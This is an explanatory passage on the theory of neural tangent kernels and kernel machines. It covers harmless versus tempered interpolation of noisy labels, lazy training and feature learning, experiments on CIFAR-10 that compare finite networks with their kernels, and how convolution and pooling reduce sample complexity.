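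The table shows only the error caused by noise. With equal eigenvalues, extra modes also reduce how much of the target the machine learns, and at 1,000 modes it learns just a tenth of any function. A second descent in the total error therefore needs extra modes with small eigenvalues, which absorb noise without taking much learnability from the favoured modes.

On this view, the Gaussian kernel in low dimension is at the peak for every sample size. It has infinitely many modes, but its eigenvalues fall so steeply that about n modes are almost fully learned and the rest hardly at all. Adding data moves the boundary between these two groups but keeps it sharp. With the Laplace kernel in one dimension, the number of partly learned modes grows in proportion to n, which keeps the coefficient finite.

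### A better bias can make noise worse

A kernel better suited to the task can cope worse with noise. In the 24-mode example, the more strongly the kernel favoured two modes, the larger the coefficient. *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation* (Aerni, Milanta and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for convolutional kernels. Such a kernel compares two inputs patch by patch, where a patch is q neighbouring coordinates, and averages the results over all positions. Its functions can combine coordinates non-linearly only if they lie within the same patch. The patch length q is the filter size, and a small filter is a strong inductive bias.

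In this setting, the inputs are random strings of d signs, the target is the product of a few neighbouring signs, n grows like a power of d, and the filter size grows like d^β, with β between 0 and 1. For a target x₁x₂ and n of order d², the interpolant's error on clean labels is of order d^(−2(1−β)). This error falls fast as d grows if β is small, but barely falls if β is near 1, so small filters suit this target. But the share of the noise variance that ends up in the predictions shrinks no faster than d^(−β/2), so with a small filter it hardly shrinks.

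The two effects cross at some filter size. Above that size, the best ridge improves on interpolation by at most a constant factor, and Aerni and colleagues proved that the best machine must fit part of the noise. Below it, the error of interpolation falls more slowly than that of the best ridge, and the best machine's training error approaches the noise level, so it fits almost none of the noise. The interpolant does best with a moderate filter, even though the smallest filter matches the target most closely.

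Aerni and colleagues then looked for the same crossing in trained networks. They generated 32 by 32 images with scattered circles or crosses, none larger than 5 by 5 pixels, and trained small convolutional networks on 200 of them. On clean labels, the 5 by 5 filter had the lowest test error. With 20% of the labels flipped, networks with small filters did clearly worse when trained until they fitted every label than when stopped at the best point, but with large filters there was no such gap. At the best stopping point, small-filter networks had fitted none of the flipped labels and large-filter networks had fitted all of them.

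A second experiment used satellite photographs, which show the same land use in any orientation. The training set contained up to twelve rotated copies of each image, and a mislabelled image kept its wrong label in every copy. More rotations lowered the error on clean data, but on noisy data they widened the gap between fitting every label and stopping early. Two orientations, half a turn apart, were enough to make interpolation harmful. The gap remained when Aerni and colleagues made the networks much wider at a fixed filter size, which suggests that it was not double descent caused by the extra parameters in larger filters.

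### Noise in neural networks

Deep networks that interpolate noisy labels are mostly tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images. They flipped varying fractions of the training labels, trained until the network fitted them all, and measured the error on clean test labels. As the training set grew, the error settled on a curve that rose roughly in a line of slope one with the noise, so flipping 20% of the training labels makes the network wrong on about 20% of new images. The error of a benign method would have approached zero at any noise level below one half. Results were similar for the ten-class version of the task and for a network without shortcuts on a larger image collection.

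In another experiment, the inputs were points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the correct label was the same for all of them, but a few labels were flipped. Fully connected networks that fit every label, including the flipped ones, still made errors on new points, even at large sample sizes.

Stopping training early can limit the harm from fitting noise. When ResNets were trained to tell 0 from 1 in images of house numbers, those stopped at an epoch chosen by cross-validation approached zero test error as the training set grew, even at sizeable noise levels. The same networks trained to the end were tempered. In a regression experiment where the labels were 1 plus noise of variance 1, a fully connected network quickly reached a test error close to 1, the best possible. Once its training error fell below 1, it could reduce that error further only by fitting noise, and its test error rose.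 The final test error was above the optimum and did not depend on the size of the training set.

These measurements were made at moderate sizes, and the limits are extrapolations. For very wide ReLU networks, a theorem by Haas and colleagues on neural tangent kernels supports the claim that late training is not benign in a fixed dimension. Results for narrower networks are patchier. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof that two-layer networks trained on a constant target with flipped labels overfit benignly when the dimension exceeds about n² log n, but that their overfitting is only tempered in one dimension. They also cite a proof that, for minimum-norm networks with a single input, overfitting is tempered under absolute loss and catastrophic under squared loss.

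Adding a spike also works in neural networks. Haas and colleagues added a small, high-frequency sine wave to the ReLU activation function, which gives the corresponding kernel a narrow peak. A two-layer network with this activation fitted noisy points on a circle exactly, and its test error stayed low to the end of training without a ridge penalty or early stopping. An ordinary ReLU network overfitted the same points. When they put the weights from the spiky network into a plain ReLU network, the spikes at the training points disappeared, leaving a smooth curve.

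## When is a neural network a kernel machine, and when does it stop being one?

A network with frozen hidden layers is a kernel machine. A very wide network can stay close to one even when training updates every layer, because its features hardly change, so kernel theory applies to it too. Ordinary networks leave this fixed-feature regime during training, sometimes within the first epoch.

### The network as a linear model in its weights

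Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x. If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values w₀, then

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output at x changes per unit change in each weight. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in w. The gradient therefore serves as a feature vector, with one feature per weight, and the kernel that goes with it is

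Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x′).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel and named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its value Θ(x, x′) measures how far a small gradient step on the example x′ moves the output at x.

That reading leads to an equation for training. Suppose gradient descent takes tiny steps on half the total squared error. Each example xᵢ pushes the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its current error, and the output at any x responds at the rate

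−[Θ(x, x₁)(f(x₁) − y₁) + … + Θ(x, xₙ)(f(xₙ) − yₙ)].

The equation is exact if Θ is computed from the gradients at the current weights, and it holds for any differentiable model. Gradient descent on a kernel machine obeys the same equation with a fixed kernel. So a network trained this way behaves as a kernel machine if Θ stays constant throughout training.

### Why width freezes the kernel

A network with m hidden units, no activation function and single numbers as inputs is simple enough to solve:

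f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)x / √m.

The derivative with respect to aⱼ is bⱼx/√m, and the derivative with respect to bⱼ is aⱼx/√m. Hence

Θ(x, x′) = xx′ × (a₁² + b₁² + … + aₘ² + bₘ²)/m.

If the starting weights are independent standard normal numbers, the last factor is an average of m independent terms. For large m, this average is close to 2, so the kernel is nearly the same for every random start.

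If the network is trained on one example, x = 1 with label 1, from a start where the output is 0 and the average is exactly 2, the gradient equations imply that Θ(1, 1)² − 4f(1)²/m stays constant during training. Once the network fits the label, Θ(1, 1) equals 2√(1 + 1/m), an increase of 41% with one hidden unit, 0.5% with 100 and 0.005% with 10,000.

The pattern arises because every gradient contains the factor 1/√m, so each weight moves by only about 1/√m. The output still changes by an amount of order 1, because each of the 2m weights contributes about 1/m to the change. The kernel barely changes, because it is an average over the units and no unit has changed much.

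Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks of any depth, with a smooth activation function and a 1/√width factor in every layer. They proved that as the widths go to infinity, the tangent kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function, and the kernel stays at that function throughout training. The function depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. For inputs on a sphere, the limiting kernel can fit any labels if the network has at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation.

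Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured how the relative change in the kernel shrinks with width. They used ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. Their theory guaranteed only that the change would shrink at least as fast as 1/√width. The measured change shrank almost as fast as 1/width, as in the toy network.

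### From a frozen kernel to ridgeless regression

With Θ constant, the training equation is linear and has an exact solution. At the end of training the prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = kΘ⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − kΘ⁻¹f₀],

where Θ is now the n by n kernel matrix, k is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, y is the column of labels, f₀(x) is the untrained network's output at x, and f₀ is the column of its outputs at the training inputs.

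The term kΘ⁻¹y is the minimum-norm interpolant for the tangent kernel, or ridgeless kernel regression. The bracketed term comes from the network's random initialisation. It is the error a kernel machine would make in predicting the untrained network's function from its values at the training inputs. Its average over many random initialisations is zero, so averaging many trained networks removes it. Subtracting each network's initial output also removes it.

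### Training only the last layer

An untrained network defines a kernel. Its output is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem the outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian process. The covariance of this process is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Its value for two inputs is the product of a hidden unit's activations at those inputs, averaged over the units, plus a constant for any random offsets.

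If you freeze every layer except the last, the features are the last hidden layer's activations, and the tangent kernel is the NNGP kernel. Training the last layer of an infinitely wide network on squared error produces a random draw from the Gaussian process conditioned on the data, and the average over draws is the minimum-norm interpolant for the NNGP kernel. Training all the layers also gives a Gaussian distribution over functions, but Lee and colleagues noted that this distribution does not come from conditioning any probabilistic model on the data.

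For one hidden layer without offsets, the two kernels differ by one term:

tangent kernel = NNGP kernel + (x·x′/d) × (average product of the activation's slopes at the two inputs),

where d is the number of input coordinates. The added term comes from training the first layer. With ReLU units and inputs of equal length, separating two inputs by an angle of 10 degrees lowers the NNGP kernel by 1.5% and the tangent kernel by 4.2%. The tangent kernel has a sharp peak, like the Laplace kernel, while the NNGP kernel is rounder. Deeper networks repeat the calculation layer by layer.

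### Scale, not width alone

The toy network divides its output by √m. If you divide by m instead, and raise the learning rate to compensate, the kernel grows by 41% at every width. This is because each weight must now move by the same amount to produce an output of 1, however wide the network is. With 10,000 hidden units, the original network's kernel also grows by 41% when the label is 100 instead of 1.

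In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called the fixed-feature regime "lazy training" and argued that it has little to do with neural networks as such. Their criterion compares how much the output must change during training with how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. If a model's output is multiplied by a large number α and its initial output is kept at zero, the weights need to move only about 1/α, and the trained function comes within about 1/α of the linearised model's. Almost any differentiable model can be made lazy this way. Larger initial weights have the same effect in a network whose output is proportional to a power of its weights, provided the initial output stays small.

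Chizat and colleagues also found that lazy training hurt performance. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional inputs, with a target computed by three hidden units. Test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020) collects results for deep convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. When the scale factor made training lazy, test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for one widened architecture and from 91.0% to 56.7% for another.

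An infinitely wide network can still learn features if it is scaled suitably. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) studies parametrisations that scale each layer's multiplier, initial weights and learning rate by powers of the width. It proves that any such parametrisation with a stable, non-trivial limit leads either to feature learning or to a fixed kernel, but not both. The standard parametrisation and that of Jacot and colleagues both lead to a kernel. The paper proposes the maximal update parametrisation (μP), under which infinitely wide networks do learn features. These networks outperformed both the NTK and the NNGP kernel on a word-embedding task and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples.

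Small weight changes don't prove that training is lazy. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random weights has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) about 16 times its spectral norm (the most it can stretch a vector). According to *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), the Frobenius norm of a training update stays within a constant factor of its spectral norm as the width grows, so the update acts mainly in a few directions. An update along a single direction can have the same spectral norm as the starting weights while its Frobenius norm is only 6% of theirs. As the width grows, the spectral norm of the updates relative to that of the weights stays roughly constant in μP but shrinks towards zero in the kernel limit.

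### Learning rate and weight decay

The derivation assumed tiny steps, but the conclusion also holds for steps of moderate size. In a linearised network, each step with learning rate η multiplies the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix by 1 − ημ, where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Training therefore converges if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that, below a critical learning rate of about this size, a wide network stays within a distance of order 1/√width of its linearisation throughout training.

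Above the critical learning rate, the linearised network diverges. A real network may still train successfully because its kernel can change. Its parameters move from the sharply curved region where they started to a flatter one, where the largest eigenvalue is small enough for the steps to converge. Large learning rates therefore change the kernel somewhat, even in wide networks.

Weight decay breaks the equivalence in a different way. A ridge on the tangent kernel penalises how far the weights move from their starting values, whereas weight decay penalises their distance from zero, so it also shrinks the random starting weights that define the kernel. In the toy network, shrinking every weight by 10% lowers Θ by 19%. Making the network wider doesn't prevent this, because weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same fraction at any width.

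### Networks against their own kernels on CIFAR-10

By 2020 researchers could calculate the kernels of infinitely wide networks well enough to compare them with finite networks. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) did this systematically for three architectures, using 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units. The two convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels and differed only at the end, where one flattened its final layer into a vector and the other averaged each channel over all positions in the image (global average pooling).

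To stay close to the theory, Lee and colleagues trained the basic finite network with squared error, a learning rate below the critical value and no weight decay. They then added the techniques engineers normally use, one by one and in combination. For the kernels, they solved the regression exactly and tuned the ridge penalty. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks with the 1/√width factors.

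| | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, basic training | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| Network, with large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping | 55.4 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| Average of 64 basic networks | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
| Tangent kernel | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Tangent kernel, whitened inputs | 59.7 | 69.8 | 83.2 |

Infinitely wide fully connected networks beat finite ones by a wide margin, even after tuning. The average of 64 finite networks almost matches the kernel, as expected if finite networks differ from it mainly by a random term from initialisation. Most of the infinite network's advantage comes from the absence of that term rather than from better features.

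The order reversed for convolutional networks with pooling, where the basic finite network was 3.6 points more accurate than its tangent kernel. Lee and colleagues narrowed this gap by whitening the images, which partly evens out the variances of the data's principal components, and they tuned the amount of whitening. It raised the kernel's accuracy by more than six points and the network's by three or four, leaving a gap that they put at 1 to 2 points.

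For flattened convolutional networks, the training method determined whether the network or the kernel was more accurate. The basic network was less accurate than the kernel, but weight decay and early stopping raised its accuracy by about 15 points, well above the kernel's. A large learning rate raised accuracy by one or two points for most architectures, and helped more when combined with weight decay.

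The fully connected result is limited, because when Lee and colleagues added randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images to the training set, a tuned fully connected network reached 69.4% accuracy and the best kernel reached 62.4%. The kernel was at some disadvantage. A kernel matrix for all the copies would have been far too large, so they had to average 50 kernel machines trained on separate sets of copies.

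These figures describe the field in 2020, when the best image classifiers had already passed 99% on CIFAR-10 with the help of pretraining on much larger datasets. A fixed kernel cannot use pretraining in that way because training does not change its features. Later work has mostly studied how the gap grows with dataset size, which cannot be measured at a single size.

Experiments at ordinary widths already pointed to a larger gap. Samarin and colleagues compared the convolutional networks LeNet and AlexNet with their linearisations. On CIFAR-10, LeNet reached a test accuracy of 62.5%, and its linearisation reached 42.3%. Widening every layer sixtyfold raised these accuracies to 78.8% and 65.6%. On handwritten digits, the same widening cut the gap from 6 points to 0.5. For AlexNet, trained to classify ten kinds of snake, the gap was 18.6 points at normal width and 17.8 at four times that width.

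Part of this gap arises because linearised networks can fail to fit their training data. The linearised LeNet of normal width classified only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. It has about 60,000 weights and would have to match ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, so it cannot fit them all. Lee and colleagues found a related problem in 2020 with linearised pooled networks, whose eigenvalues are so unequal that training accuracy stayed below 90% after ten million steps. A linearised finite network can therefore perform much worse than the infinite-width kernel, and comparing a trained network with its linearised version overstates what feature learning adds.

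### How the kernel changes during training

You can track the tangent kernel itself during training rather than compare final accuracies. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) recorded the kernel matrix of a 20-layer ResNet at many points during 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They treated each matrix as a long vector and measured the distance between two matrices as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is zero if the kernel is only scaled up, as in the toy network, and positive if the relative similarities between images change.

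The kernel changed very fast for the first two or three epochs and then drifted slowly and steadily. The slowdown also occurred when the learning rate stayed constant, so it was not an effect of lowering the rate. Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies with the data in different random orders. Copies made in the first epochs ended up in separate regions of low error, but those made after two or three epochs, when the kernel's change had slowed, ended up in the same region.

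To test the kernel at each stage of training, they trained the full network up to some epoch, linearised it there and continued training the linearised version. Linearising at the start gives the usual tangent kernel. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the test error to a third of that kernel's error or less. Networks linearised after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as the network trained normally to the end.

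Fort and colleagues also checked whether large steps explained the full network's advantage over the linearised version. They continued training the full network from the same starting points, at the lowest learning rate that still converged in 1,000 epochs. The full network still won if they switched to this rate in the first few epochs, but the advantage disappeared if they switched later. Small steps alone therefore did not keep the network in the fixed-feature regime at this width.

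Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disputed the picture of a fast phase followed by a slow one. They extracted the kernel at each moment of training and plotted its error against training time, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The kernel hardly changed for about half an epoch. Its error then fell along a straight line, with no later slowdown, until the network got more than 95% of its training examples right. A straight line on these axes means that the error shrinks by the same factor with every doubling of time. On an ordinary plot, the same error drops steeply at first and then seems to level off. Vyas and colleagues therefore point out that their measurements are compatible with the earlier ones. The disagreement is over whether there is a special early phase after which theory could treat the kernel as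 nearly fixed, and the logarithmic plots show no sign of one.

### What extra data is worth

Vyas and colleagues mainly studied how quickly error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images, and trained its kernels on the same task. The network had the 1/√width factors, so it would equal its kernel in the limit of infinite width. Test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples, n.

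| Learner | Error falls like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | n^(−0.307) | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | n^(−0.213) | 26 times as much |
| Tangent kernel of the finite network at its start | n^(−0.185) | 42 times as much |

Differences in the exponent matter more than differences in accuracy at one training set size, because their effect grows with the amount of data. If the network and the infinite-width kernel have the same error at 1,000 examples, these exponents imply that the network's error at a million is about half the kernel's.

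The result held when the width and training method changed, with every exponent still above the infinite-width kernel's. Networks a quarter as wide and sixteen times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. A learning rate three times higher gave 0.333 and one ten times lower gave 0.262, which fits the view that large steps move a network further from its kernel.

With 4,000 training examples, the network's error first fell as width increased, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer on house numbers, with 1,000 examples and widths up to 4,096 channels. Width usually helps, but under this scaling too much width keeps the features nearly fixed during training. The equivalence theorems need a width far larger than the number of training examples, but in practical networks the width is far smaller than that number.

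Vyas and colleagues then tested whether a network's final kernel accounts for its performance. They trained a network on n examples, extracted its tangent kernel and trained a kernel machine with that kernel on the same examples. The kernel machine did about as well as the network, so learning the kernel and then using it explains the network's performance. But kernels frozen earlier in the process did not keep up as the data grew. Those extracted after training on 16,000 and 64,000 examples had exponents of about 0.10, lower even than the untrained kernel's. The kernel kept improving as the network saw up to a million examples, and on this task additional data helped mostly by improving the kernel.

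The evidence comes from two-class tasks on small images with one family of architectures, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that every problem behaves this way. To explain why a learned kernel should need fewer examples than a fixed one, we need proofs about particular target functions.

### Is the optimiser to blame?

Contrary to the usual explanation, *Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) argues that an infinitely wide network doesn't need to learn features, and that kernels perform badly largely because they imitate plain stochastic gradient descent, a weak optimiser.

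The argument about features starts from the output of an infinitely wide network, which is an average, over all possible hidden units, of each unit's activation times its outgoing weight. Training the hidden layers makes some kinds of unit more common and others rarer. But you get the same average if you keep the original distribution of units and multiply each outgoing weight by the ratio of the unit's new density to its old one. Every useful unit is already in the infinite collection, so training the last layer only has to increase its outgoing weight.

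This establishes what the last layer can represent, as universality does for the Gaussian kernel, but not which function it will learn. Reweighting can require enormous outgoing weights. Suppose the hidden units' incoming weights start as standard normal numbers and training shifts every unit's weight vector by a distance of 5 in the same direction. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit this is a modest move, since a typical starting weight vector has length 28. The squared ratio of the shifted density to the starting density averages exp(25), about 70 billion, so imitating the shift by reweighting multiplies the squared norm of the outgoing weights by that factor. Unless some other combination of frozen units gives the same function with a small norm, a minimum-norm learner will fit a different function. A finite network with frozen features would need billions of units to imitate the shift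 by reweighting.

Sernau attributes the poor performance of trained kernels to the optimiser. Most large networks use Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each weight's step. Sernau built a kernel version of a close variant, ADAM*, and compared it with other replacements for the fully connected blocks in a six-layer transformer language model trained for 40,000 steps on web text. The standard kernel did worse than a block of the same size whose features were frozen at random values. Neither learns features in that block, so feature learning cannot explain the difference. The ADAM* kernel performed almost the same as the frozen block at every width tested.

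So the optimiser matters in that experiment. But the frozen block was itself at a disadvantage, and Sernau left to future work whether an infinitely wide ADAM* kernel performs as well as a block that learns its features. The attention layers also remained ordinary network layers, so the model as a whole was never a kernel machine.

The form of the ADAM* solution suggests that its advantage is speed. By Sernau's theorem, the trained function is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, so ADAM* and plain gradient descent would reach the same minimum-norm interpolant if training continued until the machine fitted every label. The choice between them matters when training stops early, as it does for language models.

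Other evidence contradicts the broader claim. In 2020, Lee and colleagues solved their kernel regressions exactly, without an optimiser, and pooled convolutional networks still performed better. Vyas and colleagues trained the network and its kernels with the same optimiser and settings. The network's exponent was 0.310 without momentum and 0.294 with the full dataset at every step, against 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel in both cases. They didn't test Adam, but *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) shows theoretically that infinitely wide networks trained with adaptive optimisers still divide into those that learn features and those that don't. The networks that don't learn features follow a non-linear counterpart of the fixed kernel, and pretraining still doesn't help them. A better optimiser can improve a kernel that hasn't finished training, but the gap that remains on images has another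 cause.

### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

A much-cited theorem seems to make the whole question moot. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that the title holds, in a certain sense, for any differentiable model. The proof is the training equation from the start of this section, added up over time. In the limit of tiny steps, the final prediction at x is the initial prediction plus a contribution from each training example:

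f(x) = f₀(x) − [∫ L′₁(t) Θₜ(x, x₁) dt + … + ∫ L′ₙ(t) Θₜ(x, xₙ) dt].

Here Θₜ is the tangent kernel at time t, and L′ᵢ(t) is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output, which for half the squared error is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of Θₜ over training. Multiplying and dividing each term by it gives

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b,

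where K is the path kernel, b is the initial prediction, and aᵢ is minus the average loss derivative on example i, weighted by the tangent kernel.

This looks like a kernel machine, but the weights aᵢ depend on the new input x, as Domingos acknowledges. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has the same weight for every input, so two inputs with the same kernel value for an example get the same contribution from it. That isn't true here. Suppose the error on some training example is −1 in the first half of training and −0.5 in the second. The tangent kernel between that example and test input A is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, while for test input B it is 0 and then 1. Both inputs have the same path kernel value with the example, yet the example adds twice as much to the prediction at A as at B.

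Domingos gives another form, in which every weight is −1 and the loss derivatives sit inside the integral. The weights are then fixed, but the integral is no longer a true kernel, because it contains the loss derivative at xᵢ but not at x, so swapping the two inputs changes its value. The formula reduces to a true kernel machine when Θₜ stays constant or changes only by a common factor, which is the fixed-feature regime.

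The path kernel depends on the training labels because they affect the path the weights take during training. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), discussing the theorem, describes the usual kernel machine as having a kernel chosen in advance. The theory of spectra and learnability requires such a kernel to predict test error before training, but nobody can compute a path kernel until training is over. The theorem also applies to networks trained on random labels, which don't generalise, so it cannot explain why other networks do.

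Domingos went further and argued that the result casts doubt on whether deep learning discovers new representations, because the features are gradients of a predefined function. But those gradients change as the weights change, and the measurements of Fort and Vyas and their colleagues show that this change accounts for much of the networks' accuracy. The theorem does give an exact account of how each training example contributed to a prediction, which Domingos saw mainly as a help in interpreting networks.

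The 2020 proof assumed infinitely small steps. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to realistic step sizes and to four common optimisers, including Adam. Their formulas give the network's output averaged over the random choice of training batches, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. Momentum adds weights that shrink as gradients get older, and Adam rescales the directions in feature space during training. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Guo and colleagues describe the kernel as evolving and data-dependent, and in their experiments it came to group inputs by class during training.

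## What does a network's architecture contribute when its features are fixed?

The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network does not learn features, so if two such networks differ only in architecture, any gap in accuracy between their kernels measures what the architecture contributes. In experiments by Lee and colleagues (2020) on whitened CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional kernel with pooling beat the fully connected one by more than 20 percentage points.

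### How wiring becomes a kernel

In a fully connected layer, every hidden unit has a weight for every pixel. In a convolutional layer, each filter covers a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same filter weights at every position. Pooling then averages a filter's outputs over neighbouring positions (local pooling) or over the whole image (global pooling).

Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, give the tangent kernel for each of these designs with one hidden layer. To keep the notation simple, they treat an image as a row of d pixels with its ends joined, so that a patch of q pixels starts at every pixel. Write x₍ₖ₎ for the patch that starts at pixel k, and h for a function that depends on the activation. Up to constant factors, the kernels are:

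Fully connected: K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d)

Local filters: K(x, x′) = average over k of h(x₍ₖ₎·x′₍ₖ₎/q)

Local filters and global pooling: K(x, x′) = average over all pairs k, k′ of h(x₍ₖ₎·x′₍ₖ′₎/q)

The fully connected kernel compares two whole images. A kernel with local filters compares each patch with the patch at the same place in the other image. Global pooling extends the comparison to every pair of patches, so moving an object across the image does not change the kernel value.

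Convolutional networks also share weights, using the same filter at every position. Without pooling, this has no effect on the kernel. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, derived the kernel of a network with separate filters at each position and obtained the same average over patches at matching positions. With shared filters, the tangent kernel also contains products between different positions, but each is multiplied by two independent random output weights, so these terms average to zero over infinitely many filters.

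The fully connected kernel is rotation-invariant because the network's initial weights are independent Gaussians, whose joint distribution is the same in every direction. An average over infinitely many units therefore depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Shuffling the pixels of every training and test image in the same way changes neither, so the kernel machine's predictions stay the same. With local filters, shuffling can change the predictions because it changes which pixels share a patch.

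### Why depth adds little without convolution

Adding layers to a fully connected ReLU network changes its kernel surprisingly little, as Bietti and Bach (2020) showed in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*. For inputs of length 1, let u be the cosine of the angle between two of them. One ReLU layer turns u into

κ(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π,

and each further layer applies κ again. The result is the NNGP kernel. The tangent kernel comes from a similar recursion.

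For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvalues of high-degree functions depend on the shape of the kernel near u = 1, where the inputs almost coincide, and near u = −1. Close to u = 1,

κ(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t + 0.30 t^(3/2).

Apply κ to this and the last term becomes 0.60 t^(3/2), and a third application gives 0.90 t^(3/2). Depth changes the coefficient and leaves the power at 3/2. Bietti and Bach proved that the power determines how fast the eigenvalues fall. In d dimensions, the eigenvalue for harmonics of degree k falls like k^(−d−2) for the NNGP kernel and k^(−d) for the tangent kernel, however many layers there are. The Laplace kernel also gives k^(−d), so on the sphere it has the same RKHS as the deep ReLU tangent kernels, with norms that agree up to a constant factor. (A network with one hidden layer and no offsets misses half of the high-degree harmonics, but adding an offset restores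 them.)

That constant factor could still matter, because in high dimensions a kernel machine learns only functions of low degree, and the rate at high degree is a poor guide to those. With 50,000 training images, tangent kernels with two, three, four and five layers classified 98.49%, 98.53%, 98.49% and 98.46% of MNIST digits correctly. On a similar set of clothing photographs, they classified 90.65%, 90.62%, 90.55% and 90.50% correctly. The Laplace kernel scored 98.39% on the digits and 90.38% on the clothing.

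The exception is a step activation, which outputs 0 or 1. Each extra layer halves the power of t, so the eigenvalues fall more slowly as the network gets deeper. But a step has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the network's hidden layers. The theorem does not cover convolutional kernels, where depth does help.

### Counting cubic functions on a small image

Counting is the easiest way to see why the wiring makes such a difference. A 32 by 32 greyscale image has 1,024 pixels, which give 179,481,600 cubic monomials, or products of three pixel values such as x₁x₂x₃ or x₁²x₂.

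Suppose that only pixels within the same 5 by 5 patch may be multiplied together. A patch has 2,925 cubic monomials and, if the edges of the image join up, 1,024 possible positions, so at most about 3 million monomials remain. If the position in the image doesn't matter either, at most 2,925 remain. The exact counts are lower, at 676,864 and 661, because overlapping patches share monomials and the same shape can sit at several places within one patch.

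| Functions available | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 1,024 | 524,800 | 179,481,600 |
| All pixels, position irrelevant | 1 | 514 | 175,275 |
| Within a 5 by 5 patch | 1,024 | 41,984 | 676,864 |
| Within a 5 by 5 patch, position irrelevant | 1 | 41 | 661 |

By the conservation law, a kernel machine can learn about n functions from n examples if its kernel weights those functions equally. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are therefore too few, by a factor of ten, to learn the quadratic functions of all pixels. They are enough to learn every quadratic function within a patch, and they outnumber the cubic functions within a patch by 75 to one if those functions don't depend on the patch's position.

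These counts treat all pixels as independent and equally variable. In real photographs, most of the variance lies in a few smooth patterns, so the effective number of dimensions is much smaller than 1,024. A fully connected kernel therefore does better on photographs than the first row suggests, and the true ratios between the rows are less extreme.

### Sample complexity for local and invariant polynomials

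Misiakiewicz and Mei proved theorems based on this kind of counting. In their setting, each pixel is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the patch covers at most half of the row. The target is a polynomial of degree ℓ whose terms each fit within a patch, and it does not change when the image shifts. The table gives its sample complexity, the number of examples that kernel regression needs to learn it, up to constant factors and for large d and q. The results hold without a ridge. The last column uses the values from their simulation, which had cubic targets, 30 pixels, patches of 10 and local pooling over ω = 5 positions.

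| Kernel | Examples needed | Simulated case |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 27,000 |
| Fully connected, global pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 900 |
| Local filters | d × q^(ℓ−1) | 3,000 |
| Local filters, pooling over ω positions | d × q^(ℓ−1)/ω | 600 |
| Local filters, global pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 100 |

For the 32 by 32 image, with d = 1,024, q = 25 and ℓ = 3, the formulas for local filters give 640,000 without pooling and 625 with global pooling, close to the exact counts of 676,864 and 661. Global pooling saves a factor of d at every degree. Local filters save a factor of (d/q)^(ℓ−1), which grows with the degree of the target. Which of the two helps more depends on the sizes, and in the simulated case pooling does.

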